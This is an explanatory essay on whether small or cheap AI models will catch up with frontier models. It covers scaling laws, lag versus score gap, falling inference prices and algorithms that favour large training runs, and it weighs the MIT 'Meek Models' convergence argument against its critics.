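# Will Small AI Models Keep Up with the Frontier? Scaling versus Specialisation

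## What the question asks, and what counts as a gap

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or part of a word. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. These are called frontier models, and they run in data centres. Other models are small enough to run cheaply, or on a laptop or phone. Both kinds are improving quickly, and researchers disagree about whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "small" in at least four senses and "gap" in two.

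### The basic terms

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model has millions or billions of them, and the computer must hold every one in memory. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Engineers often round each parameter to 4 bits, which saves space but loses some accuracy. In that form, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 808 megabytes and one with 3 billion about 2 gigabytes, according to *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for a language tutor that runs on cheap home computers. More parameters usually make a better model, but size is only a rough guide to quality. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), models with 7 billion parameters scored anywhere from 46% to 66% on questions about teaching,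 and the largest model was not the best.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so it depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and zero would mean the model predicted every token correctly and with certainty. With natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 1.7 is about as unsure as a person choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss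 describes the raw model and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving science problems and writing code. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ a good deal in use.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss from model size, data or training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one, where C is training compute:

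L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other term shrinks as compute grows, roughly halving with each hundredfold increase. The formula gives a loss of 2.55 at 10²⁰ operations, 2.12 at 10²², 1.90 at 10²⁴ and 1.80 at 10²⁶, so the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.43 and the last by only 0.10.

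Better algorithms and data make it possible to train a better model with the same number of operations. Researchers multiply training compute by these gains and call the result effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.8 and improved chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. On those figures, a fixed training budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year.

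Two further terms describe how a small model gets its abilities. Fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it further on narrower material, as a qualified doctor goes on to train in cardiology. This is the usual way to specialise a model. Distillation, a similar procedure, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model. The teacher and student can come from different companies. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training a model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

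### Four meanings of "small"

Most people who call a model small mean that it has few parameters, but the number that counts as small keeps changing. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), a market analysis, found that the industry was increasingly using "small" to mean models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rather than models in the 100-million class. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) therefore defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device without long delays, instead of setting a fixed parameter count.

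A model can also be small because its makers had little to spend on training. Gundlach and colleagues take $1,000 as their modest budget, which at their prices buys about 10²⁰ operations, and call the models trained on it "meek". Models with the same number of parameters can have very different training budgets. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters that was trained on 13 billion tokens with a single graphics processor. SmolLM2-135M is the same size, but its developers used 64 processors and 2 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the two training runs took about 10¹⁹ and 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly $100 and $16,000 at Gundlach's prices. SmolLM2-135M would fit on any recent phone, but training it cost about sixteen times the meek budget. It also scores higher, averaging 0.49 on six tests against 0.42, though the two models differ in data and design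 as well as length of training.

Price per token is a third measure, useful when a company keeps its parameter counts secret. Gundlach and colleagues use a band of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens when they compare cheap commercial models with the best. But price depends on chip costs, the seller's margin and competition as well as size, and a model that is cheap per token can be expensive per answer if it writes out pages of reasoning first. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A fixed price band therefore includes stronger models each year, even if nobody learns to do more with fewer parameters.

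The last meaning is about hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, considers what fits on one high-end gaming card. With parameters rounded to 4 bits, it puts the limit at about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and about 40 billion for the later RTX 5090, which has 32. Phones are beginning to handle models with 1 to 3 billion. These limits also depend on the length of the text, because the card must store a record of the text in progress. Epoch AI allows 6.6 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) for that record at 8,000 tokens, but a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would need about 15. On the same assumptions, the RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

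A model can be small by one measure and large by another. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, is a sparse model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for any one token, in this case about 3 billion of 35 billion. It does about as much arithmetic per token as a 3-billion-parameter model, and that arithmetic drives much of the running cost. But it needs as much memory as a 35-billion-parameter model, about 26 gibibytes on Epoch AI's assumptions, which fits on an RTX 5090 but not on an RTX 4090. Like most sparse models, it is more capable than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters and less capable than an ordinary model with the same total. A claim that "small models" have caught up could therefore be true of this model if "small" refers to active parameters, yet irrelevant to a phone owner, whose phone would need enough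 memory for all 35 billion.

### Lag and score gap

The gap between small and frontier AI models can be measured in time or in score. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a small model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best frontier model and the best small model on a given date. If scores start rising faster, the score gap can grow while the lag stays the same, just as two cars driving ten seconds apart get farther apart in metres when they both speed up.

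The distinction matters because progress at the frontier has sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier rose by 6 points a year on this index until September 2024, when reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, appeared. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year.

When both groups of models improve at the same steady rate, the score gap is the lag multiplied by that rate. With a lag of nine months, or 0.75 years, small models are 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points behind if the frontier rises 6 points a year, and 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 points behind if it rises 14. If the frontier accelerates from the first rate to the second, the extra 6 points build up over the next nine months, while small models are still improving at the old rate. The lag stays at nine months throughout. If the score gap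 had instead stayed at 6 points through the same acceleration, the lag would have fallen from twelve months to about five. Two researchers can therefore look at the same pair of curves and disagree about whether small models are keeping pace or falling behind, because one measures the lag and the other measures the score gap.

The lag is uncertain when measured from a single model's score. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 on the ECI when it came out on 14 April 2026. The first frontier model to reach that score was OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1 and came out on 16 April 2025, so the lag was almost exactly a year. The best model available when the Qwen model came out was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so the score gap was 13.5 points, close to the 14 that the trend suggests. But Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 142.1 to 148.1 for the Qwen model's score. At the bottom of that interval the matching frontier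 model is o1, from December 2024, and at the top it is GPT-5, from August 2025. The lag could therefore be anywhere from eight to sixteen months, and uncertainty in the frontier scores would widen that range. Averages over many models are steadier. Epoch AI's estimate for models that run on gaming cards, which measures the distance between two fitted trend lines, was 6 to 12 months for models released up to August 2025.

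A government that wants time to prepare for a new capability needs to know the lag, because it measures how long the capability takes to reach ordinary computers. A firm choosing a model today needs to know the score gap, preferably on its own kind of work. If a test has a maximum score of 100%, the score gap must close as both models approach that maximum, however long the lag is.

### Two questions and three positions

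"Will small models keep up?" can mean two things. The first is whether the best small general-purpose model approaches the best large one across the range of tasks people give them. An index such as the ECI addresses this question. The second is whether a small model fine-tuned for a single job, such as sorting insurance claims, does that job as well as a frontier model. The answers can differ, since the claims sorter might equal a frontier model at its own task while falling further behind in mathematics, law and everything else.

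For a single job, a small model could succeed by matching the frontier model or by being good enough for the job. The first standard keeps rising as long as the frontier model is still improving at that job, while the second is fixed. The tutor in *LLMersion* has to read texts aloud, discuss a passage and correct a learner's sentences, and its designers accept models well short of the frontier because those tasks don't require more. Where a frontier model already does a job almost perfectly, the two standards are nearly the same. The comparison also depends on whether the frontier model has had any special training of its own.

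If small models gain an ability soon after large ones, such as writing software or designing organisms, it spreads to anyone with a good home computer; otherwise it stays with a few wealthy companies and states. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, expect diffusion in some fields and concentration in others. Laws that use computing thresholds also become less effective as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American framework that set its threshold at 10²⁶. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that the company now favours a threshold of 10²⁵,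 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for any treaty that depends on monitoring large computing clusters; another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Companies that spend heavily to be first also have to earn their return before others catch up. An older forecast by CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, had the cost of training a model of given ability falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly 3.9-fold a year.

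Gundlach and colleagues argue that small models will catch up with the frontier, because extra compute brings diminishing returns while better chips and algorithms improve the models that can be trained on any budget. Others expect the frontier to pull away, and they can point to the observation that many new algorithms help large training runs far more than small ones (discussed in Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Advocates of specialisation reply that a small model trained for a particular job doesn't need to catch up in general, since most jobs use only a narrow part of what a frontier model can do.

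## The case that small models catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the fullest case for convergence in July 2025. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a frontier developer that spends more every year with a developer on a fixed budget. "Small" here means a small training budget and, in a variant of the argument, a low price per token. The researchers consider parameter count only when they examine data.

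Gundlach and colleagues argue that a frontier developer builds a large lead over a developer on a fixed budget and then loses most of it. They assume that loss falls as a power of effective compute, so each further improvement takes more compute than the one before. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute for both developers, but only the frontier developer also raises its spending. It therefore reaches the flat part of the loss curve early, and the other developer gets there later.

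### When the gap is widest

The growth rates come from earlier research. The yearly factor of 1.4 for chips is in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The factor of 2.8 for algorithms means a doubling every eight months. The compute behind the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing that by 1.4 to account for better chips gives spending growth of 3.57-fold a year.

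The effective compute of the developer on a fixed budget thus grows 3.92-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. Putting both into the scaling law and subtracting one loss from the other removes the floor of 1.7:

Gap(t) = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Here t is the time in years and C₀ is the compute with which both developers start. The gap is zero at the start, rises, and then shrinks towards zero again. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the date when it is widest:

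t = [1 / (α ln gᵢ)] × ln[ln(gₕ gₐ gᵢ) / ln(gₕ gₐ)]

The symbol α stands for the exponent, 0.155, and gₕ, gₐ and gᵢ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment.

Suppose both developers start with $1,000. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that buys 10²⁰ operations, which give a loss of 2.55, or 0.85 above the floor. The widest gap under the formula is 5.07 × 0.658 = 3.3 years.

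| Years from start | Frontier spending | Fixed-budget loss | Frontier loss | Gap in loss | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 |

After ten years, the frontier developer spends more than 300,000 times as much as its rival and has an advantage of 0.09, less than half the advantage it had when it spent 70 times as much.

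The last column follows from the same assumptions, but it shows the lag in years growing while the difference in loss shrinks. The fixed-budget model of year ten has the loss that the frontier model had in year 5.2, so it is 4.8 years behind, and the lag increases by almost half a year every year. "Catching up" in this argument means that the difference in loss becomes small, not that small developers reach each milestone sooner after the frontier does. The paper itself describes a "governance window" during which a few large organisations have a clear advantage and regulators can concentrate on them.

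The paper counts from the year when a given budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. For $1,000 it puts that year at 2017, so the gap should have been widest around 2020. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the gap for a budget of that size should peak in the early or middle 2020s.

The date depends heavily on the exponent in the scaling law, but not on the starting budget or the coefficient of 1070. An older scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and others fitted in 2020, has an exponent of 0.057. With that value the formula gives 9.1 years, and the paper gives about ten. A smaller exponent stretches the whole curve in time without changing its shape, so the decline that takes ten years in the table would take 27. Gundlach and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend much on such choices. That is fair for the direction of the trend, but anyone basing a policy on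 the date would need a fairly precise estimate of the exponent.

### Fixing the price per token

Most people who use a language model never train one. They pay someone else to run it, and they are limited by the price. So the paper also considers a buyer who can never pay more than one cent per million tokens.

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its number of parameters. When that cost falls tenfold, the same money runs a model ten times larger. A well-balanced training run also uses text in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times larger has had about a hundred times the training compute. If P₀ is the size of the model that the buyer could run at the start, and running costs fall ninefold a year, the effective compute behind the affordable model grows as

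C(t) ∝ 2.8^t × (9^t × P₀)²

That is a factor of about 227 a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. If the model a buyer can afford starts with a millionth of the frontier's effective compute, the buyer would catch up in about five years, because they could then afford to run the frontier model itself.

This version converges much faster than the fixed-budget one because of the squaring and, less obviously, because the buyer doesn't pay for the training. Somebody must still spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce the model, and then sell access at close to the running cost or release the weights. The fixed-price argument is about access to frontier models and cheap copies of them, so it doesn't help a university or a small country that wants to train its own.

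The paper acknowledges that the formula is somewhat generous. Part of the 2.8 for better training already shows up in falling prices, so the formula double-counts that part. The conclusion still has some room for error, because the affordable model gains on the frontier as long as prices fall by more than 2.2-fold a year, or 3.7-fold if the formula leaves out the 2.8 on the buyer's side entirely.

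### How fast prices are falling

The ninefold figure came from Epoch AI, which measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score had fallen on six benchmarks. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues used the slowest rate as a conservative estimate.

Newer work suggests that it wasn't especially conservative. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the earlier survey is not ideal evidence, because it counted the price per token, which ignores the length of reasoning models' answers, and because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. It puts the decline in cost at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to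 solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

The most careful figures come from the MIT group's follow-up, *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32,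 where a value below 1 means the cost rose.

The decline in open-weight models' prices is more useful for the convergence argument. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price near cost, and a falling price then reflects better technology more than shrinking profit margins. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Chips account for a factor of about 1.3, which leaves a little over threefold for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this is close to the rate of progress in pretraining, so two quite different measures of algorithmic efficiency agree.

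With 4.6 in place of 9, the buyer who started a million times behind catches up in nearly ten years instead of five. But the 90% interval for the 4.6 estimate runs from 2.2 to 9.6, and at the lower end the affordable model stops gaining. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Epoch AI suspects that distillation explains some of the fastest declines. It warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that below some number of parameters a model may be too small for strong general abilities however its developers train it.

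Prices have continued to fall in 2026, but the published indexes track the average price customers paid, which can halve even if no model becomes cheaper. On OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, the average price per token dropped 84% between early January and late November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that two other indexes have fallen by about half since their peaks earlier in the year. Over the same year, customers have changed what they buy. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, found in data from the spending platform Ramp that the share of business usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. AI agents also lower the average price because they send the same material to a model repeatedly,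 and providers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored.

List prices have moved in both directions. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Google scheduled a doubling for two of its Gemini 4 models, from $2 to $4, on 1 December 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Over a longer period, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. These declines are slower than the fixed-score figures because the models in each tier keep getting better.

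Some of the recent fall in prices may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes it partly to cheap open models and partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, even though AI remains enormously expensive to provide. If those companies are selling below cost, the fall in prices overstates technical progress. This is another reason to prefer the 4.6-fold estimate to any figure from the 2026 indexes.

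### The paper's own data

Gundlach and colleagues had little data to test their model against. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. For each date, they compared the best score overall with the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then shrank quickly. They call this a "remarkable convergence" in line with the fixed-price version of their model.

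This supports the case, but less strongly than it appears to. MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so the gap must eventually close, and cheap models could have closed part of it by reasoning at length, which leaves users paying for the extra tokens.

*The Price of Progress*, from the same research group, allows a stricter comparison because it caps the cost of running the whole test. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a cap had levelled off by late 2025, and about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. This counts against convergence at a fixed price. The results on AIME and SWE-bench Verified are more favourable to it, since the budget made little difference to the rate of improvement. On AIME, the best model under a ten-cent cap took only about three months to match the earlier result under a one-dollar cap. *The Price of Progress* suggests that reinforcement learning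 helped more on those tests, because it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run. Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the previous year's best result became cheaper to match.

When *Meek Models* sorted models by parameter count instead of price, the convergence disappeared, and the gap appeared to be constant or growing. The paper calls these data inconclusive, with good reason. Only open-weight models have known parameter counts, and parameter count is a poor guide to training compute because developers now train small models on far more text than the balanced recipe calls for, or distil them from larger ones.

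They do predict that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, taking 2023 as the year when such models were state of the art. A constant or growing gap in 2025 would then fit their theory. But that starting date is hard to accept. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so a 7-billion-parameter model can hardly have been at the frontier much later than 2019. Counting from then, the gap should have peaked around 2023 and been shrinking by 2025. On that reading, the parameter data count against the theory, or at least against applying it to models of a fixed size. A developer with a fixed number of parameters can keep adding training text and improving methods, but may reach a limit on what the parameters can hold, and a theory about budgets leaves out that limit.

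### Does everyone share the progress?

The fixed-budget developer improves only because chips and algorithms do. Both halves of that premise have come under some strain.

Chips have been improving in value for money for at least two decades, but small developers usually rent them, and rental prices depend on demand. According to Phillips, rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. When large companies bid for every available processor, $1,000 can buy fewer operations than it did the year before, even if chips have improved. A year or two of high rental prices would not matter much over a decade, though, and new chips eventually lower the price of old ones.

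Algorithms are the more serious worry, because they contribute more and a company that finds a better training method can keep it secret. Suppose that outsiders get only half of the algorithmic progress, counted in doublings, so that their factor is 1.67 a year instead of 2.8. The gap then peaks at 0.34 after 4.1 years, compared with 0.20 in the original calculation, and is still 0.21 after ten years. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow small developers down considerably, but reply that any shared progress above zero is enough in the long run. That is mathematically correct, but the long run might be several decades, and methods that help big training runs more than small ones would widen the gap further in the meantime. The result also depends on the choice of measure, as Fogelson and colleagues show in their 2026 sequel.

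Much progress has become public, which supports the premise. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the best open pretrained model of its time, using a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3, and published its techniques. It estimates that development costs generally fall threefold each year, close to the factor of 2.8 in the model.

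### Can the frontier keep spending more?

The premise that frontier spending grows 3.57-fold a year has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so spending on individual training runs may not have grown as fast. Experiments used most of OpenAI's computing in 2024.

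This growth can't continue indefinitely. A budget that starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year reaches $110 trillion after twenty years, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Chip supply will probably limit growth much sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on how many chips the world can make.

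A slowdown in frontier investment would strengthen the case for convergence only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues modelled a scenario in which that investment stops growing after five years. In the $1,000 example, the gap in year ten is then about 0.06 instead of 0.09. The frontier developer loses little performance because by year five it has already gained most of the improvement that extra compute can bring. The premise about spending is therefore the least important of the three, since small developers would catch up only somewhat sooner if it failed.

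### From loss to ability

The argument needs to link loss to usefulness, because buyers don't choose a model for its loss. The paper offers two links. The first is an S-shaped curve fitted to scores on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. The curve implies that the gap in scores between frontier and fixed-budget models starts small, becomes large and then closes. The second applies to jobs that require several correct answers in a row. The frontier model keeps its advantage for longer on these jobs, because small differences in reliability multiply.

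The other link is a thought experiment in which an ideal observer reads text and works out which of two models predicts it better. At 95% confidence, the expected number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. The paper stresses that this number rises as the models converge. In the $1,000 example, however, it rises only from 13 tokens at the widest gap to 30 after ten years, so an ideal observer could still distinguish the two models after a sentence or two. Small differences in loss are therefore not necessarily hard to detect, although a human reader would need much more text, and how much more is a guess.

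A deeper difficulty is that loss measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the limited amount there is to learn from such text, with larger models using their extra capacity on ever rarer skills. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that models generate to train other models) change what there is to learn. A model that practises on mathematics problems or writes its own exercises can acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their account of convergence applies to these methods. This exception is large because much of the progress since late 2024 has come from this kind of training.

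Diminishing returns may well apply to reinforcement learning too. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model that a hundredfold increase in this training raised the score on a mathematics test only from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think a hundred times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI replied that a few points on a chart without numbers on its axis are weak evidence, and that better methods have probably steepened the curve since. Even with steeper returns, small models could still catch up, depending on whether the returns eventually flatten out and whether small developers can get the methods.

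Average loss can also hide differences that matter. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on correct arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have almost the same loss as one that hasn't. Average loss can hide differences that matter in competition too. Opponents look for the situations their rivals handle badly, and in a race a slight difference in speed decides who wins every time. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer can win it every year with a tiny lead. Diminishing returns might come back in games once both players approach perfect play, but few contests outside board games have a perfect way to play.

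## The case that the frontier pulls away

The convergence argument assumes that better algorithms benefit every developer equally, by a factor of 2.8 a year, whether a training run costs $1,000 or $1 billion. People who expect the gap to widen reject that assumption. They argue that the best models lead mainly because they use more compute, that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, and that the leading companies keep some of their methods secret. A developer with little money would then have less compute, gain less from each published method and have no access to the secret ones. "Small" here means a small training budget, except in the discussion of cheap models that large companies make.

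### Compute at the frontier

The most direct evidence on the role of compute is statistical. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted a regression:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

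Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 27% becomes −1. The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures one company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

All the terms are on one scale, so each can be converted into compute. Shared progress between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024, raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would. In these data, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Under the regression, a model that starts with a score of 20% would reach 33% with 7.5 times the compute and 82% with 5,000 times. When Mertens and colleagues divided up the leading models' scores in this way, compute accounted for 77% of the score of an early leader,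 a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, most of them far from the frontier, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so any figure for it is an outside estimate. But even if the estimate were three times too high, the contribution of compute to the rise in scores would shrink by only about an eighth. A more serious problem is that the regression applies the same multiplier for shared progress to all developers. If a new algorithm helps larger training runs more, the regression attributes the extra benefit to compute. The 88% may therefore include algorithmic progress that only large runs could use.

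The leaders' advantage in compute may also grow. In an interview, the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel (2026) expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. That would hurt other developers but not necessarily small models, since a company with most of the chips can use some of them to train small models well.

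### Algorithms that need scale

The 2.8 in the convergence argument matches an estimate that Anson Ho and others published in 2024. They inferred from the results of hundreds of language models that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same progress in experiments but could not find it at small scale.

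They trained small models and swapped one modern component at a time, such as the method for representing word order or the procedure that adjusts the parameters, for its older equivalent. They then measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much. The biggest change they tested was the switch from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, to the Transformer of 2017, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. All the changes together, including that switch, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

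Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other research for three things they had not tested: twofold for sparse models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 in the published estimate unexplained.

To look for it, they trained the LSTM and the Transformer at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 29 million, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's loss is A × C^(−a) and the new method's is B × C^(−b). The new method then reaches the loss that the old one achieves with compute C while using less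 compute by a factor of

gain(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and every developer cuts its compute needs by the same factor. If b is larger than a, the saving rises with compute. In the paper's projections, the gain over the LSTM grows by 63% a year while training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which implies a power of about 0.35. A tenfold larger budget therefore slightly more than doubles the gain from the same invention.

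A second change also helped large training runs more than small ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the scale Kaplan's group had studied, but it wasted more as models grew.

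Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in a decade. They conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with big budgets more than smaller developers.

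The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had less than a quarter of the parameters of the smallest GPT-2. A modest error in either exponent would change the result considerably. Researchers have also spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. The history ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and the expansion of reinforcement learning.

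Even if the extrapolation is right, the contrast between 20-fold and 3,360-fold overstates the disadvantage of a realistic small developer. At the prices in *Meek Models*, 10¹⁶ operations cost ten cents. For a $1,000 budget, interpolating linearly between the two published points on logarithmic scales gives roughly 600-fold progress. Over eleven years that is about 1.8-fold a year, against 2.1-fold for developers whose budgets kept growing. With these rates in the convergence formula, the gap in loss peaks at 0.28 and is still 0.18 after ten years, compared with 0.20 and 0.09 in the original calculation. The gap still closes, but small developers take much longer to catch up.

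It is also unclear whether new algorithms still help large runs more than small ones. Small developers already use the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which are public, so the frontier can keep pulling away by this route only if researchers keep finding methods that favour scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the components added to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent, so they helped small and large runs about equally. Sparse models and reinforcement learning may be different, but the experiments did not cover them. Davidson gives an example of a sparse design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵, but stresses that these numbers are invented.

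### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of yearly progress range from less than 2-fold to 10-fold, largely because they measure different things. The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is close to a small developer's situation. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. On ten fairly easy tests, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

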